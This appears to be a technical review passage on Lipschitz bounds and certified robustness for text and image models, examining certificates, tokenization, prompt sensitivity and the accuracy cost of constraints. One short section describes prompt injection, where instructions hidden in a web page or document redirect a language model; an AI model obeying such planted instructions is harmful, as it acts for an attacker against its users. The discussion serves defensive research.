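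In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. The largest difference in any coordinate had a minimum of 0.030 and a median of 0.106 across tokens. The embeddings have 128 coordinates, so the Euclidean distance can be up to $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$ times as large, if all coordinates differ equally. The table shows how small $L$ must be to certify swapping a token for its nearest neighbour when the margin is 4.

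| Swap | Largest coordinate difference | Euclidean distance | Largest useful $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair of tokens | 0.030 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 94 to 8.3 |
| Median nearest neighbour | 0.106 | 0.11 to 1.20 | 27 to 2.4 |

These are the easiest swaps to certify, because all other tokens are further away. With $L=1{,}000$, the median swap could move the logits by 106 or more, so the bound certifies nothing at a margin of 4. A bound that permits more movement than the model's whole range of logits rules out no output, and bounds such as $10^{134}$ far exceed that range.

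Even the bound of 10 that Newhouse and colleagues report for one language model is too large to certify a swap between unrelated tokens. The bound uses RMS norms, and the model has a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens. Closing a margin of 4 takes a change in the logits of Euclidean length at least 2.83, which is an RMS change of 0.0126. Dividing by 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.0013 for the embeddings. Two orthogonal embeddings of RMS norm 1 are 1.41 apart, more than a thousand times that radius.

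Published certificates for text models often cover similarly small distances. Zhang and colleagues proved that certain attention patterns in BERT-tiny persist when every coordinate of every token moves by up to 0.001 or 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the change made by the closest token swap. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toy classifier for changes of up to 0.0001, well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. It also warns that such comparisons are not certificates. The certified region allows small changes at all positions, rather than the large change at one position that a token swap makes.

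A region built from real texts avoids part of this problem. For some sentences, Zhang and colleagues replaced the ball around one input with a region spanned by five paraphrases. This revealed differences between two attention heads that had looked identical when they used the ball. The result concerns attention patterns and does not certify the model's answers.

### How tokenization changes the distance

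A tokenizer splits the text before the model looks up embeddings, and a typo can change the split. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), word edits at a noise level of 0.1 changed the token sequence by about 9% to 11% of its length across five tokenizers. Character edits at the same level changed it by 66% to 86%, or 6.2 to 9.8 times as much.

Many language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging neighbouring pieces according to a list of rules. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2026) studies how many changes a single edit can cause in the token sequence. Under a condition on the order of the rules, the worst case is finite but grows with the square of their number. One construction with $m$ rules, for $m\ge7$, turns a single inserted symbol into

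$$\left\lfloor\frac{m^2+11m+20}{10}\right\rfloor$$

changes, or 1,112 for 100 rules. These rule lists are designed to be bad. Many practical tokenizers first split the text at spaces, which limits how far an edit can spread.

The vectors can also change when the text does not. For example, a tokenizer might normally treat "revolution" as one token, but the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell the same word. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model with about a billion parameters, trained only on the normal splits. Random alternative splits reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. An attacker needs direct access to the token sequence to choose such splits.

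Some models nevertheless tolerate very large changes in tokenization. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) describes tests that insert invisible characters between visible ones, which can break a text into character-sized tokens. The models remained surprisingly robust. One could not have predicted this from a worst-case bound based on embedding distance, which has to allow for a large change in the output.

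### Certificates that count edits

A bound can also limit the change in the logits per edit. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one into the other. For "cat" and "chart" it is 2. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, which computes such a bound for text classifiers. The classifiers are character-level convolutional networks, not transformers.

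Abad Rocamora and colleagues needed a distance that also works inside the network, where the sequences consist of arbitrary vectors, so that they could multiply the bounds of successive layers. They used the ERP distance, which is the smallest total over all ways of editing one sequence into the other. Inserting or deleting a vector contributes its norm to the total, and replacing one contributes the norm of the difference. For example, the sequences $(3,5)$ and $(0.1,3,5)$ are only 0.1 apart, because inserting 0.1 at the front of the first gives the second. Comparing them position by position, with a zero added to the end of the shorter one, would give $2.9+2+5=9.9$. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

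The classifier looks up an embedding for each character, applies convolutional layers with ReLU, adds the resulting vectors over all positions, and computes class scores with a last linear map. The bound follows the same steps:

- One edit changes the embedding sequence by at most $M(E)$, the larger of the longest embedding and the greatest distance between two embeddings.
- A convolution of width $q$ uses each input vector in $q$ outputs, each time with a different matrix $K_i$. It therefore increases the distance by at most a factor of $M(K)=\sum_i\|K_i\|$.
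- ReLU and the sum over positions do not increase the distance.
- The last layer converts a change in the sum into a change in the margin between classes $y$ and $j$, by at most the factor $\|w_y-w_j\|$ in the matching norm.

Together these give

$$|\text{change in margin}|\le \underbrace{\|w_y-w_j\|\prod_\ell M\big(K^{(\ell)}\big)\,M(E)}_{G}\times\text{number of edits}.$$

The certificate covers a number of edits equal to the margin divided by $G$, rounded down. With a margin of 2.5 and $G=1$, it covers two edits anywhere in the text. During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divided each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, so $G$ could not exceed 1.

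They trained networks with one convolutional layer on four datasets: AG-News (news topics), SST-2 and IMDB (both film reviews), and Fake-News. They compared LipsLev with brute force, which runs the model on every text one edit away, and with interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries ranges of values through the last part of the network. For each dataset, the table gives accuracy in percent under the norm with the best LipsLev result at one edit.

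| Dataset | Clean | One edit, brute force | One edit, IBP | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

Brute force gives the exact robust accuracy at one edit, so the gap between it and LipsLev shows how many robust texts the bound fails to verify. On AG-News, 62.1% of the texts are still classified correctly after any one edit, but LipsLev can verify this for only 38.8% of the texts. The two figures are much closer on Fake-News, but they come from only 50 texts, compared with 1,000 for each of the other datasets.

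LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It took about 0.01 seconds for an AG-News text, while brute force took 29 seconds. A single text can have more than 85,000 neighbours one edit away, and checking all texts two edits away was impractical. The paper claims a speedup of four to seven orders of magnitude, but the times in its results table show a speedup of about three to five orders.

The constraint greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2 validation data, unconstrained networks reached 86% to 89%, but their values of $G$ ranged from 129 to 2,850, and LipsLev certified none of their predictions. With the constraint, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, with 7% to 11% certified at one edit. A classifier that always gives the same answer would reach 55.7%.

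### Extending edit certificates to transformers

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. Nobody had computed Lipschitz constants for tokenizers, transformers without a tokenizer do poorly on character-level classification, and standard attention has no global bound. The byte-pair encoding result addresses the first obstacle, but its quadratic worst case would weaken any certificate that used it. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still present LipsLev as the edit-distance approach for text.

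The transformer of Furuya and colleagues comes closest to an attention-based version. Its bound for changes to the context uses the average distance the tokens have to move, with all tokens weighted equally. Inserting one token into a context of 999 moves about a thousandth of the total weight, so this measure treats it as a small change, as edit distance does. But if the vectors also contain position information, the insertion changes every later token's vector too. The bound's proved constant is also far too large for a practical certificate.

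Randomized smoothing can also certify robustness to edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) randomly deletes words from copies of a text instead of adding noise to them. If two texts differ in one replaced word, any deletion pattern that removes that word leaves the same text. The replacement therefore affects only the copies that keep the word, which limits how much the vote across copies can change. The method covers added, deleted and replaced words.

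### Prompt sensitivity in language models

Users often get different answers when they rephrase a question. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, relate this to the distance between the model's internal vectors for two prompts. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are these vectors at some layer and $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the next token $y$, a first-order approximation gives

$$|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)|\lesssim\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\,\|h_1-h_0\|.$$

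The true difference can be larger than the right-hand side, which Liu and Chu call an upper bound, because the formula drops the remainder of the Taylor expansion. The gradient describes the function only near $h_0$, and the function may be steep between the two prompts.

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with 12 prompt templates and 500 examples from each dataset. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. They conclude that language models push such prompts apart, whereas an image classifier pulls images of the same class together. The comparison is uneven because they scaled the image features to length 1 before measuring, which limits any distance to 2, and a distance of 70 means the prompt features were not scaled this way. Part of the growth may therefore come from longer vectors in later layers.

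In one comparison, typos moved the internal vectors further than formatting errors did, and paraphrases moved them least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since paraphrases keep most tokens intact. Within each model family, the average of their bound across layers correlated positively with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much a model's outputs vary between prompts. This correlation is useful evidence about which models are sensitive, but each family has only two or three models, and the correlation does not make the approximate bound a guarantee.

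Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, instead study random changes that leave the meaning intact. They assume that each of $n$ input coordinates shifts independently by at most $c$, and that an output has Lipschitz constant $\gamma$. For $m$ inputs, with probability at least $1-\phi$, the output then changes by less than

$$B+c\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln(2m/\phi)},$$

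where $B$ bounds the average shift that the changes cause. Zhou and colleagues argue that lowering $\gamma$ may not help if $B$ is large. But the Lipschitz condition itself implies that the average shift is at most $\gamma c\sqrt n$, so a smaller $\gamma$ reduces both parts. A separate version of their result needs no Lipschitz constant and uses the variance of the output instead.

### The bound for chain-of-thought reasoning

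In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, represent each step as $h_k=f(h_{k-1},x)$, where $x$ is the question and $h_k$ is the state after step $k$, starting from zero. They assume that

$$\|f(h,x)-f(h',x')\|\le\gamma\|h-h'\|+C\|x-x'\|,\qquad\gamma<1.$$

If the question moves by $\delta$, the difference $e_k$ between the two states satisfies $e_k\le\gamma e_{k-1}+C\|\delta\|$. Each step shrinks the existing difference, but the changed question adds a new one. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=1$, the bound is 1, 1.5 and 1.75 times $\|\delta\|$ after the first three steps, and it approaches 2 times $\|\delta\|$. In general, the bound approaches $C\|\delta\|/(1-\gamma)$, so even unlimited reasoning is not guaranteed to remove the effect of the change. If a difference of up to $R$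 in the states is acceptable, the question may move by at most $R(1-\gamma)/C$.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that more steps reduce the bound, but this does not follow from these assumptions. The bound would fall only if the first difference exceeded $C\|\delta\|/(1-\gamma)$. Both chains start from the same zero state, so the first difference is at most $C\|\delta\|$, and the bound rises with every step. They report that longer reasoning gave more consistent answers in experiments, but the theorem does not explain that finding.

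The experiments used four language models, three sets of difficult questions and many prompts. They measured disagreement between the answers by normalized entropy, which is 0 if all the answers are the same. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the normalized entropy was 0.475 for Llama2-7b and 0.097 for Qwen3-8b.

The constants $\gamma$ and $C$ are assumptions for these models. Wang and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to data, but a fitted value can be too low for inputs outside the sample. They derived constants only for linear self-attention, a simplified layer without softmax, and only for vectors of limited length. Even in that case, $\gamma$ is guaranteed to be below 1 only if the vectors are short enough. By contrast, LipsLev's $G$ and the whole-network bounds of Newhouse and colleagues come from the weights and hold for every input their theorems cover.

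### Errors over generated tokens

A vector passed from step to step is an imperfect model of text generation, because a language model adds one token at a time. If the model always chooses the token with the highest logit, a small change to the prompt vectors doesn't affect the output as long as the top token at each step stays the same. A certificate for the whole output therefore needs a radius no larger than the smallest radius among the steps. If the change reverses a near-tie at any step, the two texts differ by a full token, and the certificates for later steps no longer apply unless they also cover that swap.

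Small differences in next-token probabilities can accumulate when text is sampled at random. Suppose a change to the prompt alters the probability of any set of next tokens by at most one percentage point at every step, whatever text the two runs have generated so far in common. The two runs can then be paired so that, while their texts agree, they choose the same next token with probability at least 99%. Under this pairing, the chance that the texts differ somewhere in the first 100 tokens is at most $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This bound is weak even for a short paragraph, although many of the possible differences would not change the meaning.

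### Inserted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document that a language model reads. The instruction may add dozens of tokens, far more than the one or two character edits that LipsLev certified in its main experiments. A limit on edit size large enough to include such insertions would also include many edits that should change the answer, such as a user adding "answer in French".

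Even very short edits can change the correct answer, such as inserting "not" into a film review. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this fact to limit certificates for a detector of unsafe text. If replacing two tokens can remove the unsafe meaning, a correct detector must change its output, so a certificate can cover at most one replacement. Wang and colleagues describe a larger change that turns a numerical problem into a coding task, after which no amount of reasoning can recover the answer to the original problem.

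A sensitivity bound depends only on the distance between inputs, so it applies equally to a user's request and an attacker's instruction with the same wording. To follow the user's request and ignore the attacker's instruction, a system needs information about where each came from and whose instructions it should follow.

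## The measured cost to accuracy

Measuring this cost fairly requires comparing two models that differ only in the constraint, but in most published comparisons the constrained model also differs in architecture, optimizer or amount of training data. The most detailed results for language come from Newhouse and colleagues, who trained transformers with a limit on the norm of every weight matrix. For images, researchers also report certified accuracy, but the best certified models don't use attention.

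### A small transformer on Shakespeare

The smaller of the two language experiments used about a million characters of Shakespeare. The model predicts the next character, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the validation characters correctly and had a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a widely used reference model by Andrej Karpathy. The constrained model gave the correct character a geometric average probability of about 28%, compared with about 23% for the reference model.

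This does not show that the constraint improves learning, because the two models also differed in size and training. The constrained model had three attention and three feed-forward blocks of width 256, and trained for 2,000 steps with the Muon optimizer. Karpathy's model was twice as deep and 384 wide, and trained for 5,000 steps with AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues warn that he may not have tuned it carefully. Their model also needed an adjustment that they cannot explain: each residual layer's learning rate was set to half that of the next layer, so that later layers learned more than earlier ones.

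Their sweep of 800 small transformers gives a fairer comparison because it includes models with ordinary weight decay. The model with the lowest loss, 1.20, had an enforced constraint and a bound of 6.02. The model with a bound below 2 had a loss only 0.09 higher on this small task.

This result required a maximum weight norm of around 2. If every matrix had norm 2, the whole-network calculation would give a bound of about 1,200 for six residual connections. A bound below 2 is therefore possible only if most of the trained matrices stayed well below that limit.

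### A 145-million-parameter model on web text

The larger experiment started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Newhouse and colleagues trained on FineWeb, a collection of internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the largest single number in any activation.

| Model | Tokens (billions) | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
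|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | 0.7 | none | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | 0.7 | none | 37.4 | 3.491 | 1,464 |
| Norms up to 8, soft cap | 0.7 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Norms up to 8, spectral normalization | 0.7 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2 | 3.582 | 103 |
| Norms up to 8, hard cap | 0.7 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8 | 3.810 | 71 |
| LipsFormer | 0.7 | $10^{130}$ | 30.1 | 4.130 | 61 |
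| Norms up to 1, spectral normalization | 0.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| Norms up to 16, spectral normalization | 2.8 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |

The only model with a small bound predicts 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the baseline, and gives the correct token an average probability of about 0.6%, compared with 3.8%. Attention is probably part of the reason for the lower accuracy, because with unit norms and division by $d$, a head can barely single out one key among many.

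With norms up to 8, accuracy is only 2.9 to 4.6 points below the baseline, but the bound has more than a hundred digits. The choice of constraint matters less at this limit. Newhouse and colleagues report a final-loss variance of 0.0008, a standard deviation of about 0.03. The soft cap and spectral normalization differ by only 0.015, so neither is clearly better. The hard cap is worse than both by a clear margin.

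Matching the baseline took norms up to 16 and four times as many tokens. The total, 2.8 billion, is still less than a third of the 8.9 billion that Karpathy's original GPT-2 replication needed for the same loss. The paper does not report a model with norms up to 16 trained on 0.7 billion tokens, or a unit-norm model trained on 2.8 billion, so it is unclear how much of the final improvement came from the looser limit and how much from the additional text.

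Part of the gap at 0.7 billion tokens comes from changes to the architecture rather than from the weight limits. To make the speedrun model Lipschitz, Newhouse and colleagues removed its normalization layers, long skip connections and learned scales, which other participants had added or tuned for speed. The Modula baseline gives a rough idea of the effect. Modula is a software library based on the work of Tim Large and colleagues, whose design uses averaged residual connections and division by $d$ but keeps layer normalization. If the baseline follows that design, the architecture changes lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and the limit of 8 lowered it by another 0.9.

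The comparison with LipsFormer depends heavily on training choices. Newhouse and colleagues wrote their own version of LipsFormer for text and trained it with Muon. With AdamW, which the original used, its accuracy was 22.7%, 7.4 points lower than with Muon. The paper gives the Muon version's loss as 3.61 in one place and 4.13 in another, with the same accuracy. They also copied a setting from the official image code that randomly skips each residual connection half the time during training, which may suit repeated passes over a fixed set of images better than a single pass over text.

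The model with spectral normalization is six points more accurate than LipsFormer, and their Lipschitz bounds are close, at $10^{134}$ and $10^{130}$ respectively. These bounds don't show that the model with spectral normalization gets more accuracy for a given sensitivity, because they come from different formulas and are both extremely loose. Either model could have the larger true Lipschitz constant.

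### What a bound of 10^264 means

A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to rule out anything that could happen in practice. It guarantees that the logits move by less than 1 only if the input moves by less than $10^{-264}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point is about $10^{-45}$, so that format cannot represent such a change. The model ran its linear layers in an 8-bit format, which has far larger rounding errors.

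For input changes larger than about $10^{-241}$, the Lipschitz bound is also weaker than a much simpler bound on the same model. The first pass of the calculation limits the model's token vectors to a size of about $10^{20}$. Allowing for the last layer, the logits for any two texts can therefore differ by at most perhaps $10^{23}$.

The calculation assumes the worst case at every layer, so none of this shows that the model is sensitive. The largest activation was only 160, which suggests that the model operates far from that worst case. But small activations do not guarantee low sensitivity, because a function can stay between −1 and 1 and still be arbitrarily steep. Newhouse and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on their transformers or search for inputs where the output changes steeply, so the transformers' true sensitivity could be modest or large.

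The constraint also doesn't account for all of the fall in the largest activation from 148,480 to 160. The Modula baseline has no weight limits, yet its largest activation was already a hundred times smaller than the speedrun model's. The speedrun model also uses squared ReLU, which turns an entry of 385 into about 148,000. The smaller activations could still make it easier to train and run models with low-precision numbers, which Newhouse and colleagues suggest as future work.

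### Two image classifiers with equal accuracy

On CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues compared two small feed-forward networks that both had about 45% test accuracy. They trained one with Muon and the soft cap, which gave a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other with AdamW and weight decay, which gave 7,618.8. They attacked both on 2,000 test images with perturbations of increasing Euclidean length.

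The constrained network's accuracy fell more slowly, and it took larger perturbations to make it misclassify images. On unperturbed images, it gave the correct class a lower average probability than the other network did, but under attack this probability declined gradually, while the other network's dropped abruptly.

Both bounds use RMS norms. For 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, multiplying by $\sqrt{10/3072}\approx0.057$ converts them to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires the highest logit to exceed the second highest by 0.17 in the constrained network and by 87 in the other. A gap of 0.17 is easy to achieve, so the constrained network's bound is small enough to be useful, although the paper reports no certified accuracy.

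Here, a bound 500 times smaller did not reduce accuracy. But the comparison is limited because the networks differ in their optimizer as well as in the constraint, and because 45% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, where certified convolutional networks exceed 80%. An unconstrained network with accuracy above 80% would have more accuracy to lose.

### An optimizer that clips singular values

Limiting the weights would raise accuracy rather than lower it if it made language models learn better. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind for what they call the Lipschitz-Optimizer. They study "impossible languages", which are English texts scrambled by rules that no human language follows, such as reversing every word after a marker. They fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, on about 10 million words of such text.

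After each AdamW step, the Lipschitz-Optimizer shrinks the weights slightly, caps every singular value at a threshold, and moves each matrix back towards its pretrained values. The table gives the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The last column comes from the same paper's main experiments, which used the ordinary optimizer with the same model and kinds of scrambling.

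| Scrambling | Ordinary optimizer | Lipschitz-Optimizer | Ordinary optimizer, main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shuffle | 7.37 | 6.97 | 6.01 |
| Random shuffle | 9.38 | 9.02 | 8.44 |
| Partial reversal | 5.47 | 5.11 | 4.49 |
| Full reversal | 5.07 | 4.81 | 4.18 |
| Verb marker four tokens late | 5.35 | 5.02 | 4.49 |
| Verb marker four words late | 6.11 | 5.73 | 5.07 |

The Lipschitz-Optimizer lowered perplexity by 4% to 7% in the direct comparison with the ordinary optimizer. Jia and colleagues also report that it got as far in 200 steps as the ordinary optimizer did in 500. However, in every row, the ordinary optimizer did better in the main experiments than the Lipschitz-Optimizer did in the direct comparison, most likely because the models in the direct comparison trained for less time or with different settings. The evidence therefore supports faster early progress but doesn't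 show that the final model is better.

The gain also does not seem specific to scrambled text. Perplexity fell even on the random shuffle, which follows no rule that a model could learn. Jia and colleagues did not apply the optimizer to unscrambled English, so the gain could reflect better handling of scrambled text or better fine-tuning in general. They say that some scrambled languages became easier than natural ones, but their natural-text results come from the ordinary optimizer. Even by that comparison, the claim holds for full reversal and for markers four tokens late, but not for the other two reversal and marker languages.

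The paper does not measure whether a Lipschitz bound contributes to these results. It reports no bound for the trained models and does not test the optimizer's components separately, so the whole gain might come from keeping the weights close to their pretrained values. In its theoretical argument, the paper multiplies the norms of the linear layers and the slopes of the activation functions. It ignores the input-dependent products in attention and wrongly assumes that residual connections cannot raise the bound.

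### Certified accuracy of vision transformers

LipsFormer shows that a transformer with Lipschitz components can reach high clean accuracy on images. Qi and colleagues trained a small LipsFormer, based on the Swin vision transformer, for 300 passes over ImageNet and reached 82.7% accuracy without the usual learning-rate warmup. This result is evidence about training stability, not robustness. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) points out that the LipsFormer paper gives neither a Lipschitz bound for the trained model nor its accuracy under attack.

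CertViT (Gupta and Verma, 2023) provides certificates and keeps attention. It starts from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet with L2 attention, the distance-based design of Kim and colleagues. One step reduces the norms of the weights, and another restores accuracy. Menon and colleagues report that CertViT takes many iterations to converge and performs poorly on harder datasets.

Menon and colleagues' own model, LipShiFT, builds on ShiftViT, a vision transformer that moves some of each image patch's coordinates to neighbouring patches instead of using attention. They replaced ShiftViT's normalization and activation function with ones that have Lipschitz constants of about 1, and trained the model with a loss that rewards large margins relative to the Lipschitz bound.

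The table gives results at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. On a CIFAR image, this radius allows a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value, or about 0.65 levels in each of the 3,072 values. GloRo and LiResNet are convolutional networks, and the LiResNet results are for a 2024 version with orthogonal layers. "Generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Model | How it mixes patches or pixels | Parameters (millions) | Generated | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) |
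|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CertViT | L2 attention | 41 | no | 75.1 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT | shifts | 49 | no | 71.8 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT | shifts | 49 | yes | 73.6 | 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | convolution | 2 | no | 77.0 | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | convolution | 49 | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CertViT | L2 attention | 49 | no | 46.2 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipShiFT | shifts | 49 | yes | 44.5 | 35.8 |
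| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | convolution | 49 | yes | 62.1 | 50.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CertViT | L2 attention | 91 | no | 36.3 | 2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipShiFT | shifts | 49 | no | 36.2 | 28.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LiResNet | convolution | 49 | yes | 48.4 | 37.0 |

CertViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to that of the small GloRo network and higher than LipShiFT's. Its main weakness is that it can certify only 44% of its correct predictions on CIFAR-10, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 6% on Tiny ImageNet. LipShiFT certifies between 78% and 89% of its correct predictions on the same datasets. CertViT may certify fewer because it is actually fragile or because its bound is loose, and we can't tell which from these figures. Looseness is a plausible cause because the bound for L2 attention grows with the number of patches.

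LipShiFT is also well behind the convolutional LiResNet in certified accuracy. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 12.9 points, even though the two models have the same number of parameters and both were trained on generated images. Neither model uses attention, so attention cannot explain the gap.

The handling of dropout in LipShiFT's certificates also needs checking. Menon and colleagues trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons, and at test time multiplied the model's Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate. This is correct if the test-time network scales its activations down by the same factor. Common software instead scales them up during training and leaves the test-time network unchanged. If LipShiFT used such software, each factor of 0.9 from a 10% dropout rate would make the reported radii about 11% too large.

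Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. This is too strong if read literally, because CertViT certifies some images at the same radius as the convolutional networks. Their discussion of attention covers L2 attention, rescaled scores and LipsFormer, but not CertViT or LipShiFT. The claim fits the numbers well if it is read as being about how many images a transformer with attention can certify. A GloRo network with 2 million parameters certifies 60.0% of CIFAR-10, nearly twice as many images as CertViT with 41 million. LipShiFT is much closer to the convolutional networks, but it has no attention, so whether it counts as a transformer depends on the definition.

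### Billions of parameters without attention

LipNeXt is the largest certified model in this line of work. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, chose to do without both attention and learned convolutions because the first is hard to bound and the second is expensive to keep orthogonal. For an image $X$, each block computes

$$\sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big),$$

where $M$ and $R$ are orthogonal matrices, $p$ is a learned position signal and $b$ is a bias. The operation $S$ moves some coordinates of each patch to the patch above, below, left or right, wrapping around at the edges. The activation function $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. Orthogonal matrices and shifts preserve distances and $\sigma$ never increases them, so each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying the blocks' bounds still gives 1 at any depth.

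Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that acts on each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign, so using shifts excludes little among distance-preserving convolutions of this kind. Unlike attention, however, shifts cannot vary which patches exchange information from one image to the next.

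On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radii of 36/255 and 1. Certified accuracy depends on the radius, so values in the last column are comparable only between rows with the same radius. BRONet is another convolutional network.

| Radius | Model | Parameters | Generated | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
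| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The improvement at radius 1 is substantial, although the earlier model has only about a fortieth of the parameters. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is just half a point ahead of the BRONet trained on generated images, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. On eight H100 processors, the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass over the data, while the much smaller BRONet took 10.5 minutes.

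Increasing width raised certified accuracy more than increasing depth. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening a 32-layer model from 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

On smaller datasets, enlarging a model without adding data eventually lowers certified accuracy at large radii. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 model from 64 to 256 million parameters without training on generated images, certified accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.2% at 36/255 but fell from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. They attribute the drop to overfitting. A model with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

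These certificates depend on how close the matrices stay to orthogonal. LipNeXt approximates its orthogonal updates and removes the accumulated error once per pass over the data. It also trains in bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A 32-layer LipNeXt multiplies by 96 such matrices. If rounding left each one with a norm of 1.002, the network's bound would be 1.21 instead of 1, and the reported radii would be 21% too large.

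### The constraint, loose bounds and training choices

A few of these results compare models that are nearly the same except for one change. These comparisons help separate the possible causes of lost accuracy.

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm limit from 8 to 1 | language model with spectral normalization, 0.7 billion tokens | accuracy 36.2% to 21.2% |
| Radius in training from 36/255 to 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters, ImageNet | clean accuracy 57.0% to 41.0% |
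| AdamW to Muon | LipsFormer on text | accuracy 22.7% to 30.1% |
| Generated images added | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | clean 85.0% to 88.2%, certified at 36/255 73.2% to 79.2% |

The two LipNeXt models on ImageNet are the clearest evidence of a loss of accuracy that loose bounds don't cause. Both have the same architecture and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design. The one trained to certify a radius seven times as large has to keep its decision boundary much further from the training images, and its clean accuracy is 16 points lower. Hu and colleagues also adjusted other training settings between the two, which may account for part of the difference. Even the model trained for the smaller radius is about 26 points less accurate on clean images than LipsFormer, which doesn't have to keep its decision boundary away from the training images.

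Training choices can hide or exaggerate how much a constraint reduces accuracy. Changing the optimizer shifted LipsFormer's accuracy on text by more than the difference between many of the constraint methods. Adding generated images to the training data raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy by six points under the same constraint. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to eight points in other Lipschitz networks, and report a measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. When data is limited, more images may therefore recover much of the accuracy loss that seems to come from the constraint.

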